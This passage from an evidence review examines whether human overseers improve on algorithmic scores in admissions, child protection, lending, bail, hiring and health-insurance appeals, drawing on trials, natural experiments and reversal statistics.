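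Lee and colleagues point out that even if the true effect were zero, the officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have used it but discounted small differences. The result would also be zero if the officers never looked at the score. The researchers do not claim that the officers were performing the oversight that policies on human involvement assume. They also could not judge whether the decisions were right, because a university that weighs essays, recommendations and the make-up of a class has no single correct answer to compare with. The experiment had no group without a score and no group in which a model admitted students, so it lacks an automated baseline.

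Professionals with a complete file and the freedom to disagree were not visibly swayed by a score, which is encouraging for people who ask for a review. In the Spanish experiment described earlier, by contrast, participants gave much worse answers after seeing a wrong rating. But the university presented its score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, and no score led to automatic rejection. A bank's reviewer sees a refusal that the bank has already sent out, and may find it harder to set aside.

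### Child-protection teams with a risk score

The best evidence that people and software can do better together comes from child protection. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) randomised access to a risk score in a large Colorado county. When someone reports that a child may be at risk, a team of about five social workers usually meets the next weekday morning to decide whether to send an investigator. The teams in the trial sent an investigator in about 30% of cases. The score, from 1 to 20, predicts how likely the agency is to place the child in foster care within two years. It is based mostly on the family's history with the agency and does not include the new allegation.

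The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022, and about 170 workers took part. The researchers randomised households, and each household stayed in its group if somebody reported it again. Where the score was available, teams consulted it in at least 73% of decisions.

Grimon and Mills used hospital records to measure outcomes, so they did not have to rely on the agency's own view of which decisions were right. Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 3 fewer per 100 children. This reduction was just short of significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.068), and the January 2025 draft put it at 29%. An index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). They had specified the six kinds in advance but not how to combine them. Other ways of combining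 them gave similar results, although the result for the simplest, a count of separate visits, was only marginally significant.

The teams achieved this without investigating more families or sending more investigators to children with high scores. They investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those who stayed healthy. Their meeting notes suggest that, because the score summarised the family's history, the teams had more time to consider what had changed and whether the new allegation was serious. If so, the software helped by doing part of the task and leaving the rest to people, the arrangement that looked promising in the experiments collected by Vaccaro and colleagues.

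The findings on equal treatment are weaker. In the group without the score, Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children had worse hospital records than other children. These gaps were 50% to 80% smaller in the group with the score, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills traced to an error in how the statistical software handled their calculation. Without the score, Black children with low predicted risk were also about 60 percentage points more likely to face an investigation than other children with similar risk. With the score, the rates were comparable. The difference is large, but the trial included only 170 Black children, and the smallest group in this comparison had 23.

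The same teams decided cases with and without the score, so two kinds of spillover are possible. The trial would overstate the benefit if extra attention to one child used up the time available for another, and understate it if workers applied what they learned from the score to cases without one. Grimon and Mills checked whether children in the control group did worse on days when more of the other cases came with a score. They found no significant sign of this, though their estimates were imprecise. More reassuringly, in 11% of the cases assigned to the score, workers tried to look it up but it was temporarily unavailable, and those children fared about the same as the control group.

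The trial could not include an arm in which the algorithm decided alone, for legal and practical reasons. Grimon and Mills instead used the trial data to bound how well the algorithm could have done, and conclude that teams with the score would probably have done better on both harm and equal treatment. The algorithm alone would have sent investigators disproportionately to Hispanic and low-income families. This supports human involvement, but the algorithm was a weak comparison because its score leaves out the allegation. Under state law, the agency must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history, and must not investigate an allegation that falls short of abuse or neglect. The score can't distinguish these cases. An agency that wanted to automate the decision would presumably build a better system, and the teams' advantage over it might be smaller.

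A right to request a review would help few of the people affected in this setting. Families that teams decide not to investigate often never learn that anyone reported them. A child wrongly left in danger is unlikely to know there was a decision to contest, and the parents may not want to contest it. A family facing a needless investigation at least knows about it. Protection against wrong decisions not to investigate has to come before the decision or from checks that nobody needs to request.

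### Lenders who adjust the machine, and a lender that replaced its staff

Costello, Down and Mehta (2020), in *Machine plus man*, studied lenders who use an outside company's credit model as one input to their decisions. The researchers added a slider to the company's platform that let lenders adjust the machine's score to reflect their own judgment. According to the 2019 draft, they gave the slider to a randomly chosen half of a large group of lenders, who made credit decisions every month. Lenders in both groups had the machine's score and made the decisions themselves, so the trial compares two degrees of human discretion and has no machine-only baseline. The researchers randomised lenders instead of individual loans, so no lender switched between the two conditions, which reduces the risk of spillover.

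Costello and colleagues studied trade credit, which suppliers extend to their customers. A presentation of *Rise of the Machines*, a separate study of car loans, describes their finding as an incremental improvement on the machine's recommendations. This gives some support to letting staff depart from a score, but doesn't show whether the customers they treated differently had been wrongly refused. Trade credit customers are usually businesses, so the results don't measure gaps between groups of individual applicants, and Article 22 would seldom apply to the decisions.

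How an employer asks its staff to use their discretion may also matter. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu, a researcher at Arizona State University, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, by contrast, a warning did not stop professionals from following a discriminatory system. Two differences may explain the contrast. Warning people that a system may discriminate is not the same as asking them to question each recommendation, and a loan officer's own files give more grounds for questioning a recommendation than six facts about a stranger.

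The car-loan study is the only one of the five with a machine-only group. CUInsight's *A tale of two intelligences* names the researchers as Mark Jansen, Hieu Nguyen and Amin Shams. They worked with one of the ten largest American car lenders, and their experiment covered 2 million applications in 40 states. The software's loans had 10.2% higher profits and a 6.8% lower default rate than those made by the lender's human underwriters. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex ones, the underwriters' results fell sharply while the software's stayed fairly stable. The gap was also wider at thresholds with a high potential for conflict between the underwriters' interests and the lender's.

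This weakens the idea that people add most in hard cases, and contested refusals are probably often hard cases. But profits and defaults measure the lender's success with the loans it made. They don't show how many applicants either method wrongly refused, which is the selective labels problem again. A system can lower its default rate by choosing borrowers more skilfully or by refusing more people, including some who would have repaid. The underwriters also did the same job as the software, assessing new applications rather than reviewing refusals. The presentation cites earlier research in which human underwriters could draw on more nuanced information when a credit file was thin. Refused applicants can supply such information, but the experiment didn't test what a reviewer would do with it.

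### What a trial of requested reviews would need

The admissions design would suit reviews on request. A lender could build two equally accurate models, send each contested refusal to a reviewer, and randomly choose which model's score the reviewer sees. If reviewers reverse more refusals when shown the more favourable score, the outcome depends partly on which model's score they happened to see, an accident that the review should correct. A second group of reviewers could see no score, which the university did not try. Every applicant would still get a full review by a person with the power to change the decision.

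A single lender would need years to run such a trial. In the earlier example, 200 people a year might ask for a review, and the reviewer decides 85% of those cases correctly. Suppose that seeing the score lowers this to 75%. Even if an expert panel judged every case without error, the lender would need about 500 reviews, or two and a half years of requests, for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If the score lowered accuracy only to 80%, the lender would need about 1,800 reviews, or nine years. Lenders could shorten the trial by pooling their cases, provided that their reviewers work under similar conditions.

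## Studies of systems in use

Most institutions never run a trial, but their ordinary practice sometimes creates similar conditions. If a court assigns each arrestee to whichever judge is on duty, its judges all see a similar mix of people, so lasting differences between their results probably come from the judges. If an agency recommends release for everyone below a certain score, people just under the cut-off barely differ from people just over it, so a jump in release rates at that point shows the effect of the recommendation. If software malfunctions and displays wrong scores, researchers can see how staff handle errors that would be unethical to introduce deliberately into real families' files.

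By studying systems in use, researchers can collect thousands of real decisions made by people accountable for them. But they have to argue that the chance event that created their comparison groups was effectively random, whereas in a trial they would know that assignment was random. The studies below all concern human involvement before a decision, in courts, companies and a child-protection agency. On the whole, bail judges and hiring managers made things worse by overruling the software, while child-protection staff seem to have corrected some of its mistakes.

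### Judges and an algorithm at the same release rate

Angelova and colleagues studied bail decisions in 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The court runs day and night with judges on rotation, so chance largely determines which of the 62 judges in the data handles people who come in at the same time.

The judge gets a report with a recommendation and two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. The algorithm recommended detention for 16% of defendants. Judges overruled it in 18% of all cases, detaining 12% of the people it would have released and releasing 54% of those it would have detained.

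The comparison between each judge and the algorithm has four steps:

1. Calculate the share of defendants the judge releases, and the share of those who miss a court date or face a new arrest (the misconduct rate).
2. Rank all defendants by the algorithm's score and release them from the lowest score upwards, until the algorithm has released the same share as the judge.
3. Estimate the misconduct rate in the algorithm's group.
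4. Subtract it from the judge's rate. If the judge's rate is higher, her overrides made the decisions less accurate.

The third step is difficult because the judges detained some of the people in the algorithm's group, which creates a selective labels problem. Angelova and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes by comparing judges. For example, one judge might release 80% of defendants with low scores and see 11% of those released misbehave, while another releases 90% and sees 12% misbehave. If both saw the same mix of people, the trend suggests that a judge who released everyone with these scores would see 13% misbehave. That judge would have no missing outcomes, so 13% would also be the algorithm's rate if it released the whole group. Angelova and colleagues drew a line through the results of all 62 judges, read off its value at a 100% release rate, and repeated this for each score cut-off.

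Without random assignment, the researchers could only have made best-case and worst-case assumptions about the detained defendants, which would have put the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm anywhere from 0% to 98%.

With the extrapolation, Angelova and colleagues found that overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, at the judges' existing release rates. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% could have had a lower misconduct rate by drawing lots for the same number of releases. These figures come from the 2023 working paper, and the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 again reports the 90% and the 10%. The figure of nearly 70% is the least certain, with a margin of error from about 42% to 97%.

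The errors behind the extra misconduct harm defendants as well as the public. If a judge must release a fixed number of people, then each time she releases one more person who misbehaves, she detains one more who would not have. The judges released 83% of defendants, so 2.4 points comes to about two more wrong releases and two more needless detentions per 100 arrestees. On balance, the overrides therefore added wrongly adverse decisions. The judge in Dane County had the advantage of being more lenient than the score, but a comparison at equal release rates removes that advantage.

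The estimates imply that if the city had released everybody, the misconduct rate would have been 14.7%, lower than the 15.9% among the people the judges released. This is hard to believe, because the detained defendants would then have misbehaved at a rate of only about 9%, although the judges tended to detain people with more prior arrests. Sampling error may explain this. If the true overall rate were one point higher, which is within the usual margin of error, the rate among detained defendants would be about 15%. The main finding is less fragile. When Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst possible outcomes for everyone else, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

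### The judges who did better

The differences between judges reflect more than luck. A judge who did one point worse than the algorithm in the first half of her cases did, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second half. The estimates for individual judges were still too noisy to rank them, so Angelova and colleagues divided them into a stronger and a weaker group. A judge needed only a 10% chance of beating the algorithm to count as strong. Even with this low threshold, the stronger group had 1.5 points less misconduct than the algorithm's decisions would have led to, and the weaker group had 3.5 points more.

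The two groups of judges overruled the algorithm about equally often, and for people with similar records. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group. No other part of a judge's background, including years of experience, gender, race, party and legal training, was significantly linked to which group the judge was in.

The stronger and weaker judges apparently differed in how they used information that the algorithm ignored. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from the recorded data that the algorithm also had. The two models performed almost equally, and both did slightly worse than the algorithm. The stronger judges did better than the model that imitated them, so whatever else they considered helped them, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs.

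The researchers found several possible reasons. Weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact was a strong indicator of risk. They were more likely than stronger judges to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which predicted misconduct. They also set money bail more often, while stronger judges relied more on supervision and on conditions concerning drugs or alcohol. In a survey of 28 judges, the weaker ones gave more weight to race, and the stronger ones to mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant could afford.

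Weaker judges also overreacted to other people's crimes. After they heard a case in which a defendant had allegedly committed a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower on average over the next four shifts. A chart in NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), shows the rate falling to about 12 points below normal before recovering. The stronger judges hardly reacted. Across all judges, the drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than one point for white defendants.

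The stronger judges were generally both more accurate and fairer. Among defendants equally likely to misbehave, they left a smaller gap in release rates between white and non-white people than the algorithm would have, though they didn't close it. About a third of all judges achieved this.

These judges usually decided from the report before the hearing. Hearings took place by video, lasted under five minutes and seldom included a question to the defendant. Judges who heard more from defendants might have had better reasons to overrule the algorithm, but the data can't show whether they would have.

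### What the judges were trying to achieve

The method treats a judge as less skilled if more of the people she releases miss court or face a new arrest. This is fair only if all the judges were trying to prevent such misconduct. In this city the law forbids them to consider anything else when deciding on release. But some judges may have cared more about violence than about missed court dates, or wanted to release certain defendants for reasons the law doesn't allow.

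Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis counting only missed court dates, then only new arrests, then only arrests for violence, and got similar results. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. They also split the cases by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. In every subgroup, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

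These checks can't rule out every motive. If a judge releases a father so that he can keep his job, and he then misses a hearing, the method counts the release as a mistake. Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that if judges have hidden aims like this, they could conclude only that a judge fell short of her legal mandate, not that she predicted badly. Money bail is another complication. A judge may set a modest sum expecting the defendant to go home, but if he can't pay it, the study counts him as detained.

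The method is difficult to apply where officials may pursue several aims, as in sentencing or college admissions. Lending is closer to bail, because a lender mostly wants to know who will repay. A lender could adapt the method to estimate how many wrong refusals reviewers miss when applicants ask for a review. Suppose two reviewers take contested refusals from the same queue. One reverses 40% of them, and 90% of those borrowers repay. The other reverses 60%, and 80% repay. If the trend continues, a reviewer who reversed every refusal would have 60% of borrowers repay. That would mean about 60 of every 100 contested refusals were wrong. The stricter reviewer corrected 36 of them and missed 24, and the more lenient one corrected 48 and missed 12.

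That estimate would be much less reliable than the one for bail. The bail judges released between about 70% and 95% of defendants, so the line had to extend only from about 95% to 100%. Here it has to extend from 60% to 100%, and two reviewers are too few to show whether it is straight.

### A recommendation added to a score

The bail judges saw both a score and a recommendation, so it isn't clear which influenced their decisions. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a policy change in Kentucky to separate the two. Judges there already had access to a predicted risk level (low, moderate or high) for each defendant. From June 2011, the state also recommended that they not set money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk, without changing how risk was calculated.

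Albright compared cases just below the boundary between moderate and high risk with cases just above it, before and after June 2011. Judges could see the risk level before the change too, so the boundary already mattered. Albright subtracted the earlier difference from the later one to isolate the effect of the new policy. On this measure, decisions without money bail rose by around 40% in cases near the boundary. Across all low-risk and moderate-risk cases, they rose by about 50%.

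But the policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. To estimate how often judges had already used it, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same on both sides and any jump in decisions must come from the risk level alone. Comparing the jump before and after the change, Albright estimated that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. After correcting for the other 20%, Albright concluded that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

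The recommendation gave judges no new information about the defendant. Albright suggests that it reduced the blame they would face for a mistake. If a judge releases a defendant on the state's advice and the defendant commits a crime, the designers of the recommendation share the blame. Another possible explanation is that judges simply wanted to comply with state policy.

The same judges with the same scores made quite different decisions once the state attached recommendations to the scores. An organisation could therefore change its override rate by rewording the screen, which matters for any attempt to judge human involvement by that rate. Kentucky's recommendations favoured leniency, so most defendants they affected probably benefited. In a bank where the screen recommends refusal, the same effect could work against applicants. Albright doesn't test whether the additional lenient decisions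 were correct.

Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that the gap in incarceration between Black and white defendants grew after the same reform, according to the summary in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020). One reason was that judges in counties with more white residents followed the recommendations more closely. Another was that judges overruled ratings of low or moderate risk more often when the defendant was Black. Judges' choices about when to depart from the recommendations thus widened the gap, and an auditor who examined only the recommendations would have missed this.

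### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Selective labels are also a problem in hiring. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) approaches it by comparing managers at 15 companies that recruit for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The companies gradually introduced an online test whose software rates each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers could still hire anyone, whatever their rating.

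Hoffman and colleagues studied 445 managers, who hired about 91,000 of some 400,000 applicants after their companies introduced a test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, with green the best. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired one applicant over another with a better rating. Managers who made many exceptions hired people who left sooner, even after the researchers allowed for the ratings of the applicants they had to choose from. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made many should have ended up with better staff.

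How long recruits stay matters to these companies because half of the recruits leave within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training. The test predicted length of stay fairly well. Among workers who had already left, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red. Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that exceptions were associated with higher output per hour, for which a manager might accept a shorter stay, but they had output figures for only about a quarter of the recruits.

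This evidence is weaker than the bail evidence because applicants weren't randomly assigned to managers. A manager whose green applicants happened to be weak that month may have had good reason to hire a yellow one. The data also omit job offers. If every green applicant turns the job down and the manager then hires a yellow one, the hire looks like an exception but isn't one. Hoffman and colleagues tried to limit both problems statistically but couldn't remove them. They also had no comparison group in which the test alone decided whom to hire, so they can't say how much a company would gain by forbidding exceptions.

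"Discretion in Hiring" measures the quality of recruits from the employer's point of view, by how long they stay. Vacancies are limited, so each genuine exception to the hiring test gives one person a job that another might have had under the test alone. If the applicants who would stay longest are the ones who deserve the jobs, managers who made many exceptions tended to reject the wrong people. But hiring someone who leaves after two months for a better job is not necessarily a mistake.

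### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The child-protection agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a system that did not work as intended, unlike those in the studies of bail and hiring. Since August 2016, software has given the agency's hotline staff a score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. The software calculates the score from records of welfare, criminal justice and other public services. If a child's score for predicted risk of removal from the home reaches 18, staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate the report.

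For a time, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low, though most were only slightly wrong. The county disclosed the fault, and De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores with the correct data for reports up to December 2017. This gave them both the score staff saw and the score they should have seen for 11,802 reports, each about one or more children.

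Staff responded to the tool. Among reports that should have required an investigation unless a supervisor agreed otherwise, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the tool arrived to 71% afterwards. But they didn't follow it blindly, and the clearest evidence is how they handled reports whose scores were too low. When staff saw a score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of the reports whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. The agency later offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range. This suggests that staff had found real problems, although nobody can check the families they didn't investigate.

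Staff found it harder to correct errors in the other direction, which could lead to a needless investigation. They investigated 66% of all the reports that the tool flagged for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those it flagged by mistake. If the flag had been binding, the agency would have investigated all of them, so human involvement spared 43% of the wrongly flagged families an investigation. But staff also chose not to investigate 34% of all flagged reports, so they were only somewhat more likely to overrule a mistaken flag than flags in general. De-Arteaga and colleagues saw no such clear pattern for scores that were too high but below the highest range.

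Staff could make up for the fault without noticing it. They had heard the caller's allegation, which was not part of the score, and could look up the family's correct history in a separate system. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues doubt whether people who start the job with a score on the screen would do as well. They are also unsure whether the tool should display the facts behind its score. If it had, staff might have spotted the zeros, or they might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the original records.

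In most of this analysis, the reference verdict is the score the tool would have produced with the right data. This comparison shows how far staff made up for a data fault, but not whether they could improve on the tool when it worked properly.

### The racial gap with and without the staff

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) also tested whether staff in Allegheny County widened or narrowed racial differences, by comparing their decisions with what the tool alone would have done. The paper originally reported a racial gap of 20 percentage points under the tool alone and 9 after staff decided, and Lee and colleagues cite those figures.

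In April 2022 the county told the researchers that their data contained errors, such as identification numbers that could refer to more than one child, and sent new files. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The table gives the corrected figures. Its second row is calculated from the number of children they list at each risk level.

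| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone, all children it rates high-risk | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, only those it marks for mandatory investigation | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

The rule in the first row, which Cheng and colleagues used as their automated baseline, would have led to investigations of about 59% of these children, while staff investigated about 47%. Some of the difference in the gap could therefore come from the rule's lower threshold. The threshold probably doesn't explain all of it, because even the rule in the second row, which selects only about 27% of the children, leaves a wider gap than the staff did.

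The racial gap in staff decisions was smaller than the tool would have produced alone, but the tool never decided alone. As the last row shows, the gap was almost the same as in staff's decisions before the tool, so the tool may have made little difference to it in practice. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who used an overlapping period, also found no significant change in racial disparities. However, the Colorado trial in *Better Together* found a smaller racial gap among low-risk children when teams had the score.

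*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a GroupLens blog post by some of the same researchers, offers an explanation for the Allegheny result. One worker looked at criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs, and thought a prison term ten years earlier had no bearing on the present report. If Black parents more often have such records, workers who discount old records will narrow the racial gap, even if they don't intend to.

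A smaller racial gap in investigations doesn't show that the decisions were right. When staff decided, the agency investigated 17.7 fewer of every 100 Black children and 6.9 fewer of every 100 white children than the tool would have selected. Some of these families avoided a needless investigation, but some of the children may have needed help. Cheng and colleagues tried to tell these cases apart by checking decisions against the events that the tool predicts. In the original data, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and staff with the tool for 46.5%. In the corrected data, the tool was right for 48.4% and staff for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about which was more accurate. The racial gap in accuracy was almost unchanged by the correction. In the corrected data, it was about 13.6 points for the tool alone and 5.8 for staff.

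### Why overruling helped in one place and hurt in another

The studies partly disagree because they measured different effects of human intervention. De-Arteaga and colleagues focused on cases where they knew the score was wrong, so they mostly saw whether staff corrected or missed the tool's errors. Angelova and colleagues measured the net effect of all overrides, including those of correct recommendations. The bail judges must have corrected some errors too. The staff in Allegheny County may have introduced errors that nobody has counted, for instance among the third of flagged families they didn't investigate. They could have compensated for most of the faulty scores and still done worse overall than a tool that worked correctly.

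The quality of the score also matters, because a person can usefully overrule software only where it makes mistakes she can recognise. When Allegheny County's database reported zero prior contacts for a family with a long history, the score was badly wrong, but staff could find the contradicting record in a few clicks. The bail scores predicted misconduct almost as well as a modern machine-learning model that Angelova and colleagues built for comparison, and 95% of judges did worse than that model. There was no software fault for judges to find, and most of the remaining errors involved people who looked safe on paper but weren't, or the reverse. After Allegheny County repaired its software, staff had fewer errors to correct, and overruling the tool as often as before would have become riskier.

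Staff also need information that the system lacks. The hotline workers had the caller's account of what was happening to the child. The bail judges had little beyond a report, and defendants rarely got to add anything. But more information is not enough. The hiring managers could interview applicants and still did worse the more they departed from the test, perhaps because interviews are a poor guide to how long someone will stay in a call centre. For judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little evidence so far on when departures from an algorithm improve decisions.

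Hearing records can help explain unusual decisions. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied 22,361 bail cases in Harris County, Texas, where magistrates hear from a prosecutor and a public defender. They generated large sets of simple rules that imitated each magistrate about as well as possible, then identified the decisions that none of the rules could explain, which made up between 2% and 33% of a magistrate's cases. The researchers read the hearing records for a sample of these decisions. Every one involved an error in the data, a charge from outside the county, or a detail that the magistrate mentioned but the database lacked. Magistrates evidently notice things that software working from the database would miss. The study has no data on what happened to the defendants afterwards, so it can't show whether these decisions were better. It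 also found that two magistrates given similar cases reached the same result only about 55% of the time, which suggests that the result often depends on which magistrate is on duty.

Finally, the result depends on the outcome researchers treat as correct. Bail law in the mid-Atlantic city names the outcomes that matter, so scoring judges by them is reasonable. A child-protection worker also has to consider whether an investigation would help, whether the agency has recently visited the family, and whether it has enough investigators. Stapleton and colleagues compare scoring such workers by the tool's predictions to judging players at a game they aren't playing. The decision can also produce the outcome used to test it. An agency can remove a child from home only if it learns about the family, so an investigation prompted by a high score makes removal more likely, and the removal then counts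 as proof that the score was right. If staff decline to investigate the same family, that proof won't appear, and the agency's records will look the same whether the decision was good or terrible.

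## Appeal and complaint statistics

The judges, managers and social workers in the previous section acted before a decision was final. Appeals and complaints are closer to intervention on request, because a person who has received a decision, or someone acting for them, asks for a review. American health insurers and European complaint bodies now publish records of them. These records usually show how often people won, but not how many of those who never appealed could have won.

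### What a reversal rate can show

Suppose an insurer refuses 100,000 requests for treatment. Patients appeal 10,000 of the refusals, and reviewers reverse 8,000. If the reviewers are always right, 8,000 of the appealed refusals were wrong and 2,000 were right. Nobody has reviewed the other 90,000, so the share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 8%, if all of those were right, to 98%, if none were.

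With t for take-up and r for the reversal rate, the limits are:

Lowest share of wrong refusals = t × r  
Highest share of wrong refusals = 1 − t × (1 − r)

The distance between the limits is 1 − t, here 90 percentage points, so it depends only on the share of people who appeal. If the reviewers had reversed 20% of the appeals instead of 80%, the range would be 2% to 92%, which is lower but just as wide. At the 80% reversal rate, the appeals may have corrected every wrong refusal or only about one in twelve.

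Even this range depends on the reviewers being right. If they reverse refusals for anyone who complains, some of the 8,000 refusals they reversed may have been correct, and the lower limit falls towards zero. If they uphold refusals too readily, the upper limit rises.

Another assumption, that people with a good case are more likely to appeal, would narrow the range. Unappealed refusals would then be wrong no more often than appealed ones, so at most 80% of all refusals would be wrong. But the assumption fails if the patients with the best claim to treatment are too ill to fill in a form.

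The insurer can replace the assumption with data by re-examining a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. If a reviewer checks 400 of the 90,000 and finds 60 wrong (15%), then about 13,500 unappealed refusals were wrong. Including those corrected on appeal, about 21.5% of all refusals were wrong, with a margin of error of about three points, and appeals corrected roughly 37% of the wrong refusals. The reviewer has to ask the sampled patients for documents, as an appeal would have done, or the sample will miss errors that the file doesn't show.

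Encouraging people to appeal, the method described earlier for loan reviews, also narrows the range. Suppose the insurer sends a partly completed appeal form to 10,000 refused patients chosen at random. Without the form, 1,000 of them would have appealed and 800 would have won. With it, 3,000 appeal and 1,400 win, so between 14% and 84% of the refusals were wrong. The form prompted 2,000 more appeals, of which 600, or 30%, succeeded. If the 7,000 patients who still didn't appeal have no better cases than those 2,000, the upper limit falls to 35%. These estimates assume that reviewers judge as carefully when they have three times as many appeals.

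### Refused care in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the American public health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. In 2024, about 33 million people had a Medicare Advantage plan, in which a private insurer provides the cover. Almost all of these plans require prior authorisation for some services, meaning the insurer must agree to pay before the patient gets the care.

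In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers refused 4.1 million prior authorization requests in full or in part, 7.7% of the total, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, an American health policy research organisation. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals. By the formulas above, between 9% and 98% of all the refusals were wrong, or between 380,000 and 4 million.

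KFF offers two explanations for the high reversal rate. Insurers may have refused care they should have approved, or the original requests may have lacked the documents to justify it. In either case, the patient waits for treatment. AHIP, the insurers' association, blames paperwork, according to the trade news site Healthcare Dive. A refusal for a missing document can be justified by the file but still factually wrong, like the refusal of the car buyer who had repaid the debt.

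The share of refusals appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, and the insurers reversed more than 80% of appealed refusals in each of those years. If patients with the best cases had always been the first to appeal, the additional appeals should have been weaker and lowered the reversal rate. If only half of them had succeeded, the overall rate would have fallen to about 70%. The consistently high rate suggests that many unappealed refusals are also wrong. A trial that randomly encouraged some patients to appeal would give stronger evidence, because the insurers may have changed what they refuse.

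KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that six large insurers reversed an average of 67% of appealed refusals in 2025. This looks lower than earlier figures but does not necessarily mean that reversals became rarer, because the new figure covers only non-urgent requests and weights each insurer by its membership rather than its number of appeals. Kaiser Permanente, which reversed only 40%, is therefore weighted by its membership even though its members appealed just 1.6% of refusals in 2024.

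Insurers had to publish only percentages for 2025, so readers can't tell what share of refusals people appealed or calculate even the minimum share that were wrong. An insurer that reports 0% reversals doesn't have to say whether it rejected every appeal or received none. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, has proposed requiring insurers to publish the underlying counts.

### Refusals after a hospital stay

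Appeals also vary by type of care. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), covers 19 insurers' decisions in June 2024 on admission to skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after leaving hospital. The figures for rehabilitation facilities and long-term hospitals come from a companion report, as cited by Healthcare Dive. The last two columns of the table use the formulas above.

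| Refused care | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Lowest share wrong | Highest share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| Rehabilitation facility | about 33% | 43% | 14% | 81% |
| Long-term hospital | about 33% | 36% | 12% | 79% |

The reversal rate on appeal was more than twice as high for refusals of nursing care as for refusals of long-term hospital care. But patients appealed the hospital refusals almost twice as often, so the lower limits on the share of all refusals that were wrong are much closer, at 17% for nursing care and 12% for hospital care. The true share could even be higher for hospital care.

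Reversal rates can also mislead in government-run Medicare, which requires prior authorisation for only a few services. In 2022, according to KFF, 63.9% of appeals against refusals of medical equipment succeeded, compared with 26.3% for ambulance transport. But only 1.5% of equipment refusals were appealed, compared with 19.6% of ambulance refusals. Appeals therefore overturned about 1% of all equipment refusals and 5% of all ambulance refusals.

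UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, received 42% of the appeals over nursing facilities and reversed 99.7% of those refusals. Healthcare Dive reports that the inspectors attribute the high overall rate of 95% largely to this company. But the other insurers must have reversed about 92% to produce that average, so UnitedHealth accounts for only a small part of the high rate.

The 99.7% reversal rate could mean that UnitedHealth wrongly refused nearly everyone who appealed, or that it gives way to almost anyone who objects, whatever the merits. In the second case, the reversals don't establish that the refusals were wrong, and the lower limit of 17% no longer holds. The inspectors say their data can't show which refusals were inappropriate, though they conclude from the reversals that some patients were initially refused necessary care. Either way, appeals almost always succeeded,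 but nobody appealed 82% of the refusals.

Delay harms patients even when their appeals succeed. Most of these patients wait in hospital, where they run up further bills and risk infection, and starting rehabilitation late can leave them needing more care.

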